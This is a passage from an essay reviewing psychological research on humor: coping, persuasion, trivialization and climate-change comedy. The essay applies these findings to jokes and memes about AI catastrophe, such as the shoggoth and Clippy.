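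These experiments don't show that a joke mocking an AI company does less good than a gentle one, because their mocking jokes were mostly about victims, strangers and animals who had done nothing to the joker. Samson and Gross point out that prisoners of war have described jokes about their guards as a great help, because the jokes gave them a sense of mastery where they had no real control. Obrdlik thought the same of Czech jokes about the German occupiers. People who draw the shoggoth with a smiley-face mask are also making fun of a company they can't control. The experiments apply better to people who are uneasy about AI themselves and deal with it by sneering at others who say so. Such people may get some relief, but perhaps less than they would from laughing at their own worries, as in the Deepgeek post.

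### Joking compared with calm reasoning

People can also calm themselves by thinking sensibly about a situation, and this might work just as well as joking. *Humorous Coping and Serious Reappraisal* (Samson, Glassco and colleagues, 2014) compared the two in 57 students. For a practice picture of a man with stitches in his forehead, the sample joke was that he now had a great zombie costume for Halloween. For a picture of vets operating on a dog, the sample serious thought was that the dog had perhaps been sick and would be better soon.

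Joking was harder than serious reappraisal. The students fully succeeded in finding a joke for 59% of the pictures and a serious reappraisal for 71%. They failed completely at joking for 20% and at serious reappraisal for 12%. When they succeeded at least partly, joking reduced negative emotion more. On a scale from 1 to 9, their negative emotion averaged 3.62 after a joke and 4.25 after a serious reappraisal, compared with about 5.4 when they only looked at the pictures.

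The students rated the same pictures again online a week later. Pictures they had joked about scored 4.48, pictures they had reappraised seriously scored 4.80, and pictures they had only looked at scored about 5.1. The benefit of joking over just looking had shrunk from nearly 1.8 points to a little over 0.6, but it lasted without the students having to make the joke again.

These averages overstate how much joking helped, because Samson and colleagues left out the pictures for which students couldn't think of anything. Those were probably some of the most upsetting pictures, and more of them were left out of the joking rounds than from the others. A person who is terrified of AI may, like a student looking at the worst photograph, be unable to think of anything funny.

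People with a history of serious distress can still benefit from humor. In *Is it worth turning a trigger into a joke?* (2019), Braniecka, Hanć and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 55 patients in remission from major depression. Humor reduced their negative emotions and increased their positive ones.

The sample jokes and serious thoughts also differ in what a person has to believe to be comforted. The thought that the dog will soon be better helps only if the person believes that prediction, which might be false. The joke about the zombie costume doesn't require believing a prediction or denying that the man needed stitches. If jokes about AI doom work the same way, they could make people feel better without changing their beliefs, as relief theory predicts.

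### Memes in a pandemic

Research on COVID-19 is more useful here than research that uses photographs of accidents. Participants faced the danger of COVID-19 before, during and after the experiment, while the accidents in the photographs were already over and had happened to someone else.

In an online experiment, Myrick, Nabi and Eng (2022, *Consuming Memes During the COVID Pandemic*) showed 748 people either memes or other content. The memes showed animals or people, with captions about COVID-19 or something else. According to Michigan Public (2021), participants rated how cute and funny the material was, how it made them feel and how much it made them think about the pandemic.

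People who saw memes felt more positive emotion than people who saw the other content, and they thought less deeply about what they had seen. But they were no less anxious, no less stressed about COVID-19 and no more confident that they could cope with it. Memes were indirectly connected to confidence, because they made people feel better, and people who felt better were more confident about coping. The researchers controlled only what people saw, so the experiment can show that memes improved people's feelings but not that feeling better made them more confident. People who were already confident may have been more cheerful.

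People who saw meme captions about COVID-19 thought more deeply about the material and felt less stressed about the pandemic than people who saw unrelated captions. People who thought more deeply were also more confident about coping. Memes with animals were cuter but were associated with less thought and less confidence. Distraction doesn't easily explain these results, because it should work best when a meme has nothing to do with the threat. The results suggest that someone worried about AI might get more from a meme about AI, such as the shoggoth, than from one about kittens.

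Myrick told Penn State the study was evidence that "memes about COVID actually help people cope with COVID". The comparison between captions supports this, but memes in general relieved stress no more than the non-meme content did. PsyPost's *Memes can help people psychologically cope with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) also quotes Myrick as saying that this was one experiment, which the team needed to repeat with other groups.

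Strick returned to the subject during the pandemic with *Funny and meaningful* (2021), which reports six studies in the United States, the Netherlands and Britain comparing funny messages with touching ones. The first three were correlational and suggested that funny messages lift people's spirits by giving them pleasure. Strick concluded that messages that are both funny and moving console people best, but most memes about AI doom don't try to be moving.

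### Living with a threat for months

All these experiments measured feelings within minutes or, at most, a week. People who take AI doom seriously may have to live with the threat for years, and the evidence over periods that long comes mostly from surveys.

*Effectiveness of a Humor-Based Training for Reducing Employees' Distress* cites a survey of 179 firefighters at two points in time. Traumatic events at work seemed to do less harm to those who coped through humor. In a survey of 73 older adults, coping humor was also related to mental health. Firefighters are a good comparison in one respect, because they know the danger is real and will return. But firefighters who are coping well for other reasons, such as a supportive crew, probably find it easier to joke.

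Other long-term findings are less encouraging. Samson and Gross cite earlier research that found only weak and inconsistent links between people's sense of humor and their well-being, and no link with how long they lived. Funny material improved people's moods in experiments but had no lasting effect on their mental health. One study found higher death rates among people who had been very cheerful at the age of 12, possibly because they worried less about risks to their health. If so, their cheerfulness harmed them even though it felt good, and critics of jokes about AI doom fear that the jokes do the same.

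Surveys also suggest that joking isn't a reliable sign that someone is facing a problem. *Humor Coping Reduces the Positive Relationship between Avoidance Coping Strategies* (2023) notes that people who cope through humor tend to report more strategies both for dealing with a stressful situation and for avoiding it. In The Irish Times' *Is it any wonder Gen Z has embraced dark, gallows humour?* (2026), the psychologist Charlotte Armitage calls dark jokes a way for young people to "metabolise" constant dread about the climate and other threats. But Armitage thinks that people who respond to pain only with dark jokes may be avoiding it, and that an endless supply of such jokes online can make hopelessness seem normal. This is a clinician's opinion, not the result of a study, but it fits how many people see jokes about AI doom: several times a day on a phone rather than once in a laboratory.

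### Whether relief costs action

Waterlow thought that Soviet citizens who joked about Stalin's arrests found it easier to go back to work afterward. Ford, Feinberg and Lam (2019) studied a milder version of this problem in *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*. They asked whether people who calmed themselves down about the election result would also do less about it.

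In *The Political Is Personal* (2023), Ford, Feinberg and colleagues then studied ordinary political news. They followed 198 people for two weeks and another 811 for three weeks. Every evening, participants described a political event they had thought about that day and how it made them feel. They also reported how hard they had tried to manage those feelings, how well they had succeeded, and how motivated they were to do something such as donate money, protest or contact a representative.

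On days when people managed to think about politics more calmly (reappraisal) or take their minds off it (distraction), they felt better and were less motivated to act. The differences were small. In the larger group, each extra point of success at reappraisal, on a scale from 0 to 6, went with 0.13 points less negative emotion and 0.02 points less motivation. For distraction, the figures were 0.12 and 0.03.

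In the University of Toronto's *Researchers find a daily dose of politics leads to stress*, Brett Ford said that people who handle the stress of politics better "are also less likely to be politically involved". The diaries offer better evidence that people are less motivated to act on days when they handle the stress better. People who were generally good at reappraisal weren't reliably less motivated than others in either group. Even the daily pattern could arise because, when little happens in Washington, it's easier to stay calm and there is less to protest about.

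Experiments deal with that problem. In one with 922 people, those who watched a political talk show felt much worse than those who watched a nonpolitical video but were more motivated to act, by 1.3 points among Democrats and 1.1 among Republicans on a scale from 0 to 6. In another, 1,277 people watched a clip from Rachel Maddow's or Tucker Carlson's show. Some were told to reappraise the news, some to distract themselves by imagining everyday tasks like brushing their teeth, some to accept whatever they felt, and the rest to respond naturally. Reappraisal and distraction both reduced negative emotions such as anger and worry. People who felt less of these emotions reported greater well-being, but they were less motivated to act and said they were less likely to donate, volunteer or protest in the next six months.

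Ford and colleagues did not include humor among the strategies they measured. In one of the diaries, participants reported whether a political event had amused them, but they weren't asked whether they had joked about it. After answering all the questions in the experiments, participants who needed cheering up could watch a montage of kittens.

A joke might also reduce people's motivation to act, since it can work by reappraisal or distraction. But the comparison is less direct because of the instructions given to the reappraisal group, which *The Political is Personal* reproduces in its supplement. They suggested telling oneself that these events would be "a blip" in 20 years, or that the news media often blows politics out of proportion. Anyone who believes this has less reason to act, whatever they feel. Lists of chatbot blunders that "prove" we're safe from robot overlords offer the same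 kind of comfort, so they could well reduce motivation too. The joke about the AI safety researcher in the therapist's office doesn't suggest that the danger is small, though it could still reduce motivation by making people less upset.

Bao, Duker and Ashokkumar (2026) later found the same trade-off in *Political Is Personal*, which surveyed 1,188 people in five waves during the 2024 US presidential election. Those who managed their emotions successfully felt better and had weaker intentions to act politically. The survey covered a longer period than a single video, but its finding is also a correlation.

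Nieman Lab quotes an early summary of the diary research, which found that people who accepted their emotions without trying to change them had greater well-being and were no less politically active. But the improvement in well-being was tiny, and acceptance didn't reduce the negative emotions people reported in their diaries. They may have stayed motivated because they were still upset. Gallows humor might resemble acceptance when it openly admits the danger, but people tell such jokes partly to feel less bad.

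A good reply to the worry about action is that terrified people don't necessarily act either. *Humour facilitates environmental advocacy* (Posthuma, 2025) reports the view of Massih Zekavat, a researcher at the University of Groningen, that constant fear about the climate can leave people numb or trapped in anxiety, and that humor and satire can keep them engaged. Lifton's account of psychic numbing leads to a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons. If a person has stopped reading about AI because every article makes them feel sick, a joke that lets them read the next one could make action more likely.

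Research on climate humor offers some evidence that joking helps people bear a threat. After a semester-long class at the University of Colorado in which students made comedy about climate change, 90% felt more hopeful about the subject and 83% thought their commitment to action was more likely to last, according to Popular Science's *It's OK to crack jokes about climate change*. The project's researchers write in The Conversation's *Climate comedy works* (2024) that comedy gives people emotional relief, which lowers their defenses. But the students had also spent months making something together, which might have raised their hopes whatever the subject or style, and they were only predicting that their commitment would last. On the podcast Talking Climate, Sara Yeo and Julia St. Andre of the University of Utah discussed research suggesting that gentle, relatable humor can increase hope and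 reduce burnout among young people anxious about the climate.

Ford accepts part of the reply. In the University of Toronto's *Too upset to stay engaged?*, Ford cites students who survived the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and said publicly that they wanted to stay angry so they would keep campaigning for gun control. Ford thinks this anger can be useful but is a heavy burden, and suggests people may need some relief to get through the day and enough distress to stay motivated.

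The studies of the trade-off are much larger and better controlled than the research behind the reply, but they lasted weeks at most or, for the election, one campaign. That is too short to detect someone who stays furious for three months and then gives up politics. The larger diary study found that a day's motivation fell by a few hundredths of a point, which an activist might reasonably accept if it helped them stay involved for another year.

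Whether joking does more good than harm probably depends on how frightened someone is to begin with. The reader who cried over Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post could feel less distress and still have reason to act. A person who says "maybe 20" at a party and sleeps well has very little distress, and a joke that removes it may also remove their only reason to act.

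## Experiments on whether humor makes a problem seem smaller

A joke can also weaken someone's reason to act by changing what they believe about the danger. Researchers have tested this trivialization claim with jokes about drunk driving, unsafe sex and hair in restaurant pasta. The jokes often make a message seem less serious, but the effect is usually small, and people's liking for a good joke offsets much of it.

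### Only a joke

Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne (2007) described two opposing effects of humor on persuasion. Humor reduces counterarguing, or thinking up objections to a message while taking it in, but increases message discounting, or dismissing the message as "only a joke". Schiro's (2016) doctoral dissertation on public service advertising, *Using Humor to “Sell” Good Life Choices*, cites this work as a case in which the two effects roughly cancel out, leaving funny messages about as persuasive as serious ones.

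Both effects probably have the same cause. Someone who thinks AI doom is nonsense may read a serious article about it mainly to look for mistakes. A cartoon of Clippy offering to turn people into paperclips contains no claim to refute, so the same person may just laugh, but it also gives them no reason to change their mind.

People don't have to discount everything in a joke. Miczo and Zhao (2026), in *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, discuss talk show host Conan O'Brien's 2016 joke that Donald Trump had dropped to second place in a national poll but was still first among Germans of the 1930s. A listener could dismiss the punchline and still learn about the poll. Similarly, a viewer who dismissed Jon Stewart's jokes about killer robots could still have learned that the AI industry was going to police itself.

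*A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018) pooled 89 studies of humor and persuasion and found no support for a sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive with time because people remember what it said but forget why they discounted it. Nabi and colleagues thought funny messages might work this way, and Schiro adds in support that people remember jokes well and tend to assume that whatever comes to mind easily is important. If jokes did have a sleeper effect, one about AI doom could start to worry someone weeks after they laughed at it.

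### Public service ads

McGraw, Schiro and Fernbach (2015), in *Not a Problem*, used public service ads to test whether humor makes a problem seem less pressing. They expected that it would, because people associate humor with situations that aren't serious. They paired funny and serious ads on the same subject. The funny ad about drunk driving compared it to kicking a sleeping grizzly bear, while the serious one showed a mother and child crying as the police told them that the father was dead. For obesity, the funny ad had a talking french fry, and the serious one compared giving a child junk food to giving a child heroin. People who had seen a funny ad thought the issue was less important to solve.

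The researchers then worked with a nonprofit that wanted to teach young adults about sexual health. Its funny ads led to fewer searches for health information than a serious version did. This is some of the best evidence for the trivialization claim, because looking something up takes effort, and people who warn about AI doom want listeners to make that kind of effort. However, people may have searched less because they enjoyed the ad and felt finished with it, even if they thought the problem was just as serious.

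Schiro, who had helped write the earlier paper, later showed the same ten pairs of ads to 491 people for a dissertation supervised by McGraw. The study found no overall difference between the funny and serious ads. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the seriousness of the problem at 5.29 after a funny ad and 5.32 after a serious one. They were also about equally willing to learn more or donate three dollars.

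Schiro suspected that the funny ads trivialized their subjects but that people's liking for the ads hid the effect. People rated the funny ads 5.11 for likability and the serious ones 4.45, and those who liked an ad more also rated its problem as more serious. After Schiro controlled for liking, the adjusted seriousness rating was 5.19 for the funny ads and 5.43 for the serious ones. By this estimate, trivialization lowered the rating by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

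The estimate is rough because people rated the ad and the problem in the same questionnaire. Someone who already cared about drunk driving might have liked any ad against it, so liking the ad may not have made the problem seem more serious. Humor also didn't always make an ad more likable. People who found an ad only slightly funny, below about 2.7 out of 7, liked it less than the average serious ad. A bad joke about AI doom could therefore make a warning seem less serious without making people like it more.

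Schiro's other three studies each addressed a weakness in this one but had weaknesses of their own. In one, 235 people saw an ad against texting while driving that showed a tombstone with the driver's last text message. The message was either funny, such as "100 mph and texting, #yolo", or plain, such as "Be there soon". The funny and plain ads were much more alike than the bear and crying-family ads, and again there was no overall difference.

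In another study, Schiro gave people the same ad and asked them to list reasons why it was serious, reasons why it was funny, or some of each. Afterward, 68% of those who had listed only serious reasons chose to learn about apps that discourage texting while driving, compared with 49% of the others. Humor may not explain this large difference, because the people who had looked for humor didn't find the ad much funnier. They did like it less, perhaps because they resented having to look for humor in an ad with a gravestone, and they were just as likely to sign a pledge not to text while driving. Schiro called the conclusions "tentative at best".

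The last study compared funny ads with uplifting ones to test whether any pleasant ad makes a problem seem smaller. The 81 students liked both kinds equally, but they rated the problem lower after a funny ad (5.03) than after an uplifting one (5.55). So humor may trivialize a problem in a way that other pleasant feelings don't. However, the difference was only borderline statistically significant, and the students didn't reliably find the funny ads funnier than the uplifting ones.

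Schiro combined the studies and found no detectable overall effect of humor on how serious a problem seemed or on what people intended to do about it. Schiro concluded that funny ads may still be worth making because more people see them. More than 126 million people had watched "Dumb Ways to Die", a funny Australian ad about train safety. If, for example, a serious ad persuades 5% of its viewers and a funny one persuades 4%, the funny ad would need a quarter more viewers to persuade as many people, which a popular funny ad can easily get.

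Schiro's results apply mainly to jokes that are fairly funny, because few people found any of the ads hilarious.

### Funny complaints

People who complain, like people who warn about AI, want others to accept that something is wrong. *Humorous Complaining* (McGraw, Warren and Kan, 2015) found that joking helps complainers get attention but makes it harder for them to get help.

Researchers asked 75 marketing students in Milan to post a complaint on Facebook and randomly told each student to make it funny or serious. After a day, the funny complaints had an average of 9.1 likes and the serious ones 5.6, though both kinds drew about the same number of comments. Students in Colorado who read the complaints remembered the funny ones better, but were only slightly more willing to share them, with an average rating of 2.63 out of 7 for the funny complaints and 2.42 for the serious ones. Humor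 probably increases sharing more for well-known jokes about AI doom, because those are the best of a very large number.

People don't seem to expect humor to help them warn others. When McGraw and colleagues asked Facebook users why they had posted their latest complaint, 27% of those who had written a serious one said they wanted to warn others, compared with 6% of those who had tried to be funny.

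To test whether joking makes a complaint less likely to get attention, the researchers asked 105 people to imagine that they managed several restaurants and had to choose which of two complaints to handle first. In one pair, a customer joked that an overcooked steak was like a hockey puck, while another reported a hair in the pasta without joking and said they wouldn't be back. The researchers had picked pairs that other people found equally negative. Only 40% of participants chose to handle the funny complaint first.

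In their most carefully controlled experiment, 1,214 Facebook users read a complaint that supposedly came from a close friend studying in Italy. Each of the 37 complaints had two versions with the same words, one ending with a laughing face and "#lol" and the other with an angry face and "#ugh". Of those who saw the laughing face, 12% would have sent a private message to check that the friend was okay, compared with 16% of those who saw the angry face. For posting a comment of sympathy or concern, the figures were 4% and 9%.

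People rated the complaints only slightly funnier with the laughing face than with the angry one (2.97 versus 2.82 on a five-point scale). But the laughing face made the complaints seem much less serious, which explained the loss of sympathy. So a sign that someone is joking may make others less concerned even if they don't find the joke funny. In Schiro's pooled analysis, attempts at humor also slightly lowered people's ratings of a problem, whether or not they were amused.

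However, the experiment had no version without a face, so the result could be due to the angry face raising sympathy, the laughing face lowering it, or both. The readers may also have judged correctly, because a friend who is laughing about a problem probably needs less comforting. That inference is less safe with gallows humor, because a frightened person who jokes about AI doom may seem calm, and a listener could conclude that there is little to fear.

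The researchers' last study used Amazon reviews of sugar-free gummy bears that had a violent laxative effect. They collected 46 one-star reviews and had 334 people rate them. The funnier a review was, the less sympathy people had for the writer (a correlation of −0.42) and the less willing they were to compensate the writer when they imagined working for the company (−0.60). But Amazon customers had more often marked the funnier reviews as helpful.

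The raters also thought that the funnier reviews described a worse failure by the manufacturer, yet they felt less need to put it right. This differs from the problem that critics of jokes about AI doom usually describe. A joke might leave people's estimate of the danger unchanged, or even raise it, while making the danger feel like something that nobody has to deal with. These ratings are only correlations, though, and the customers with the worst experiences may simply have had more to joke about.

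A funny complaint can get so much attention that it no longer depends on sympathy. After United Airlines refused to compensate the musician Dave Carroll for a damaged guitar, he posted a comic song, "United Breaks Guitars", in 2009. Millions of people watched it, and it became a public relations disaster for the airline. McGraw and colleagues suggest that such publicity can push an unresponsive company to act. People who want AI companies to change are also unlikely to get far by appealing to one manager's sympathy, but they may do better with a large audience that is laughing at the company.

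### When the serious version is frightening

People sometimes play down serious warnings, which complicates the claim that jokes trivialize a problem more than serious warnings do. Schiro reviews protection motivation theory, which psychologists developed to explain how people respond to frightening messages. According to this theory, people first need to believe that a danger is severe and could affect them. They then consider whether anything would work against it and whether they could do it themselves. If they can, they tend to act. Otherwise, they tend to reduce their fear by telling themselves that the danger isn't so bad, which is a form of defensive avoidance.

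People who make seat belt ads can tell viewers to buckle up, but people who warn of AI catastrophe rarely have such a simple action to recommend. Their readers may reasonably doubt that writing to a politician or joining a protest will make much difference. The theory implies that many of these readers will decide the warning is exaggerated. A joke that makes the danger seem a little smaller might then do no worse than a serious warning that people refuse to believe.

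Schiro cites Conway and Dubé (2002), who studied humor about threatening topics, for the idea that a joke can make people feel safe enough to think about a frightening problem. If they are right, making a problem seem less serious could help a warning about something terrifying, even though it hurts an ad about a dull problem.

Humor might also help with reactance, the mixture of anger and negative thoughts that can make people resist a message when it seems to threaten their freedom to choose. *Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025) reports an experiment from April 2021 with 190 Americans who weren't yet fully vaccinated against COVID-19. They read a post that seemed to come from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Some versions included a joke that anyone who had survived an arcade ball pit as a child didn't need to worry about what was in the vaccine.

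People who found the post funnier felt less reactance. But the joke also increased reactance independently of how funny people found it, and this effect was nearly twice as strong, so reactance rose overall. The researchers suspect that the joke made the agency seem flippant and disrespectful toward people with doubts at a time when infection rates were high.

Another possible explanation is that people who read the joke missed the best reason in the post to get vaccinated, because the joke replaced the agency's statement that every approved vaccine was highly effective. People who post a picture of a shoggoth instead of an argument about AI also risk leaving out the best reasons for their view.

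If the researchers' explanation is correct, it matters who tells the joke. People expect a comedian like Jimmy Fallon to be flippant, but they expect a public health agency to be serious. They probably expect the same of an AI company discussing whether its products could kill people.

### The pooled results

Walter and colleagues found that humor makes messages slightly more persuasive on average, which counts against any claim that joking usually ruins a serious point. The overall correlation between humor and persuasion was 0.13. At that correlation, someone who saw a funny message would be more persuaded than someone who saw a serious one about 57 times out of 100, where 50 would mean no difference.

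The effect was largest for knowledge, with a correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.12 for attitudes and 0.09 for what people intended to do. This fits the idea that people can learn something from a joke while discounting its point. A person might learn from the shoggoth meme that companies train their models to be polite, without becoming more worried about AI or more likely to do anything about it.

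These averages combine research from many fields and may not hold for a catastrophe. A joke could be less effective at persuading people that a danger is serious than at persuading them of something pleasant, because it might make the danger seem less serious. Schiro's null result for public service ads is a better guide here than the small positive average, though it comes from far fewer studies.

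Walter and colleagues also found that persuasion first rose and then fell as messages became funnier. Schiro found that people's liking for an ad rose at an increasing rate as it got funnier. Together, these results suggest that the funniest joke about AI doom may be the most popular without being the most persuasive. Humor related to the message also worked better on people already highly involved in the subject. For AI, that would favor jokes like the shoggoth among people who follow the field, but the finding is less informative about people who have never thought about AI.

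Many jokes about AI doom are satire. In *From Punchlines to Punches*, Dobmeier, Brooks and colleagues (2023) pooled 33 studies with 7,469 participants and found no overall persuasive advantage for political satire. They distinguished light-hearted (Horatian) satire from harsher (Juvenalian) satire. Fallon's remark about Trump and the word game Wordle is light-hearted, while a sketch in which an AI company's executives sell tickets to the apocalypse would be closer to Juvenalian. The overall result suggests that satire of an AI company wouldn't persuade more people than plain criticism would, though a satirist may have other good reasons to write it.

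### Who finds the joke funny

An average effect near zero could mean that humor affects nobody, or that it persuades some people and puts off others. *Understanding the many uses of humor* (Gutierrez, 2026) describes a study in which Nicholas Carcioppolo of the University of Miami and four graduate students sorted people by whether they favored what a message recommended and whether that view came from their deeper values.

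People who opposed the recommendation because of their values found the least humor in the messages and were the hardest to persuade. They could also take a mocking joke as a personal attack. One ad for flu vaccination, headed "Nobody's giving out free microchips in this economy", mocked people who believe that vaccines contain microchips. People who supported the recommendation because of their values found the most humor, but many of them would have followed it anyway.

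Carcioppolo thinks persuaders should concentrate on the people in between, whose opinions don't rest on their values. Some of them mildly oppose the recommendation but may go along with it under social pressure. Others think it's a good idea but not an important one, and may need only a little encouragement.

If this applies to AI, a joke about foolish skeptics would be a poor way to persuade someone who sees technological progress as a moral cause. It might do more to persuade someone who thinks AI safety sounds sensible but has never given it much thought. A joke that mocks people who worry about AI doom should have the same limits, and would be unlikely to persuade LessWrong users.

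In this study, people who found an ad funny also had better attitudes toward what it recommended. The humor may have persuaded them, but prior agreement could also explain the result, because people laugh more easily at jokes they agree with and the strongest supporters laughed most. Similarly, someone who shares the shoggoth meme and worries about AI may well have been worried before sharing it.

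### One funny clip and one serious clip

Many experiments on humor compare one funny message with one serious message, which makes it hard to tell what the humor did, because the messages also differ in other ways. One of the two ads about drunk driving had a bear and the other had a grieving child, and a grieving child might make drunk driving seem more serious than any other ad would, funny or not. Schiro also noticed that some of the serious ads were distressing and others were cheerful. Comparing a comedian's routine about AI with a news report has the same problem, because the speaker, facts, length and music may all be different.

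Miczo and Zhao reviewed the methods of 34 experiments on humor in the media, leaving out advertising. Fifteen of the studies took their material from existing television and other traditional media, the most common source. About two-thirds measured how funny people found the material, but only five measured whether it put them in a good mood, and ten measured neither.

Even when researchers ask how funny the material was, they often use the answers only to confirm that the group shown the humorous material was more amused on average. Miczo and Zhao object that this leaves amusement, the supposed cause of the effect, unexamined. People often disagree about what is funny. If half the audience loves a joke and the other half finds it tasteless, the joke may change many people's minds in opposite directions and still have no average effect. Miczo and Zhao recommend that researchers create their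 own material, compare different amounts or kinds of humor, and use each person's amusement to help explain that person's response.

The complaints with laughing and angry faces come closest to following this advice, because the words stayed the same. They also show why it is hard to follow, since a very small change hardly makes a message funnier, and a change big enough to make people laugh usually alters the content too.

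### The Clippy joke

None of these experiments used a joke about AI doom, so applying their results to such jokes is an inference. The joke about Clippy breaking people down into atoms is a good example, because Nick Bostrom made nearly the same point seriously.

More people would probably share and remember the Clippy version, as they did with the funny complaints. They might also learn its main idea, that a machine can be dangerous without hating people. Readers who loved the joke would probably end up about as worried as those who had read Bostrom, while readers who found it feeble might end up slightly less worried. If both versions ended with a request to write to a politician, the joke could well lead to fewer letters, since the funny complaints and the funny sexual health ads were both worse at getting people to act.

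An important reason to doubt these predictions is that the jokes in Schiro's study worked against settled beliefs. Nearly everyone already believes that drunk drivers kill people, and even after a funny ad, participants rated the problems well above the middle of the scale. Many people haven't decided whether AI doom is a real danger or a science fiction plot, and the tone in which they hear about it may influence them. The Clippy joke could affect them much more than any joke about drunk driving, either by making the danger seem like fiction or by showing them for the first time why anyone takes it seriously.

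An experiment could test whether humor makes AI risk seem smaller by giving all participants the same text of Bostrom's argument and adding a picture of Clippy for half of them. The researchers would need to ask participants how likely they think an AI catastrophe is before they read anything and again a week later, when some might have forgotten that the argument came with a joke.

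## Experiments with comedy about climate change and AI

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether jokes about AI catastrophe change how dangerous people think AI is. The closest substitute is research on comedy about climate change, another global threat that some people fear and others ignore or deny. In some of these experiments, comedy made people slightly more worried about the climate. It had less effect on whether they acted, and researchers who repeated one experiment did not find its encouraging result again.

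### A funny weather forecast

Skurka, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2018), in *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, compared funny, frightening and plain warnings about climate change by showing each person in a large sample of young adults one of the three warnings or a control video. Inside the Greenhouse's *Can climate change humour spur political engagement?* describes the warnings as a weather program in which an actor playing a meteorologist called Bob Smith talks about heavy rain, droughts, deadly wildfires and coastal flooding. Smith gives the same information each time and changes only his delivery, which makes the comparison much fairer than one between ads that differ in both content and tone.

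Young adults who saw the funny or the frightening forecast were more willing than the control group to take part in climate activism, such as contacting government officials or joining an organization. But only the frightening forecast directly made climate change seem riskier. The funny forecast seemed to motivate people without changing how much danger they saw. This fits neither the idea that humor trivializes a danger, which should have made people less willing to act, nor the idea that it alerts people to a danger, which should have made the risk seem greater.

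The effect also depended on age, even among young adults. According to Inside the Greenhouse, 18-year-olds who saw the funny forecast were 22% more willing to engage in activism than those in the control group.

Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, using the same videos and questions and a similar sample. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterward. This time neither the funny nor the frightening forecast made young adults as a whole more willing to engage in activism, and the frightening one didn't make climate change seem riskier. As before, the funny forecast made climate change seem riskier to participants aged 18 to 21, but not to older ones.

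The age result deserves some confidence because it appeared twice. But it covers an age range of only about four years, and it concerns how people see the risk rather than what they intend to do about it.

Skurka and colleagues considered several explanations for the failure, including the difficulty of studying persuasion on an issue that is changing quickly. The videos were the same, but their young audience may have changed. Someone who had grown up with school climate strikes and constant news about wildfires would have had little to learn from Bob Smith. The first result could also have been partly luck.

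Public attention to AI has changed even faster. The same experiment with a joke about AI doom could have produced different but correct results in August 2026 and in October, after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Researchers should probably repeat such experiments within a year or so and record what participants had already heard about the danger.

### Whom the comedian mocks

Unlike Bob Smith's forecast, which is about the weather, most television comedy about climate change is about people. Feldman analyzed segments from *The Daily Show* and *The Colbert Report* in *The Portrayal of Global Warming on The Daily Show*. A large majority of the segments said outright that global warming is real, and their most frequent target was climate skepticism.

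Comedy that mocks skeptics may not work on them. According to the disposition theory of humor, people don't enjoy jokes at the expense of someone they like. A skeptic may therefore stop listening before the comedian gets to the science.

An experiment with the talk show host Jimmy Kimmel gives some support to this worry. Satire usually mixes humor with indignation, so a researcher who shows people an ordinary clip can't tell which of the two affected them. In one monologue about climate change, recounted in The Week's *Jimmy Kimmel has a surprisingly strong, scientific, and sassy message*, Kimmel joked that the Republican politician Sarah Palin might want global warming because Alaska is cold. He then turned indignant, saying that the idea of Palin knowing more than 97% of scientists was offensive and dangerous.

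Skurka, Niederdeppe and Nabi (2019), in *Kimmel on Climate*, edited a climate segment from Jimmy Kimmel's show to separate the effects of humor and indignation. Young American adults saw a version with both, only one, or neither, and a control group didn't see the segment. The segment could affect how risky viewers thought climate change was and what they intended to do about it, but only under certain conditions. Leaving out the humor also helped narrow the gap between Republicans and Democrats in how risky they thought climate change was.

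The comedian came closer to uniting the two parties when not joking, which challenges the idea that jokes are the best way to reach a resistant audience. But the result doesn't show that all jokes divide people, since Republicans may have disliked these particular jokes from this particular host.

A comedian can also make fun of skeptics by pretending to agree with them. In a video from the satirical news site The Onion, a fake climate scientist complains that it is hard to fool the whole world about global warming. He calls getting every scientist to repeat the lie "a colossal undertaking". Viewers have to work out for themselves that a conspiracy on this scale is absurd.

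In *Using humor to engage the public on climate change*, Becker and Anderson (2019) report that in their earlier research, this sort of irony made people more certain that climate change is happening and raised their sense of the risk. The effect was strongest among people who hadn't considered the issue very important. Nautilus' *A Scientist Walks Into a Bar*, apparently describing the same research, says the effect was strongest among climate skeptics. These are different groups, since many people who don't care about the issue accept the science. The researchers' own description is safer to rely on. It still supports a version of the awareness claim, because people who aren't interested in a danger are the most likely to skip a serious article about it.

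In their 2019 experiment, Becker and Anderson compared the Onion video with a more playful one from The Weather Channel, which joked about both sides. In the Weather Channel video, climate change has ruined small talk about the weather. One surfer complains about the cold, and another accuses him of melting the glaciers. About a third of the 141 students in the experiment watched a news report about a Ferris wheel accident instead.

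Students who watched the Onion video said they had thought harder about its message than those who watched the Weather Channel video (an average of 3.42 compared with 2.75 on a scale from 1 to 5). They were also somewhat less inclined to dismiss the video as a joke (3.04 compared with 3.38), but that difference could easily be due to chance, so the data don't support Becker and Anderson's conclusion that viewers quickly discounted the Weather Channel video. The Onion video mocked only one side, but it was also harsher and more ironic, so the experiment can't show which of these differences made students think harder.

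The Onion's viewers also reported more counterarguing, which is normally a bad sign for a persuasive message but is ambiguous here. The speaker is a fake scientist who claims that global warming is a hoax, so a student who disagreed with him may have been agreeing with the video's point. The questionnaire couldn't distinguish objections to his claims from objections to that point. Researchers who test ironic jokes about AI will have the same problem when a viewer disagrees with a comedian who welcomes the robot overlords, because they can't easily tell whether the viewer is rejecting the literal statement or the point behind it.

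If the difference between the two videos does come from taking sides, ironic detachment about AI may prompt less thought than satire with one target. Brian Phillips's tournament bracket about AI doom mocked people on every side, so a reader could enjoy it without finding a reason to think harder about any of it. A sketch in which an AI executive cheerfully explains the company's plan for surviving its own product might give people more to think about. One experiment with 141 students is weak evidence for this prediction.

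Becker and Anderson summarize two earlier experiments in which Paul Brewer and Jessica McKnight found that clips from *The Daily Show*, *The Colbert Report* and John Oliver's *Last Week Tonight* strengthened people's existing views about climate change and their belief that scientists agree about it, particularly among those who weren't very interested in the issue. In Oliver's best-known segment on the subject, he staged a "statistically representative" debate, with 97 people on one side and three on the other. Someone who remembers the crowded stage also remembers roughly what share of climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet.

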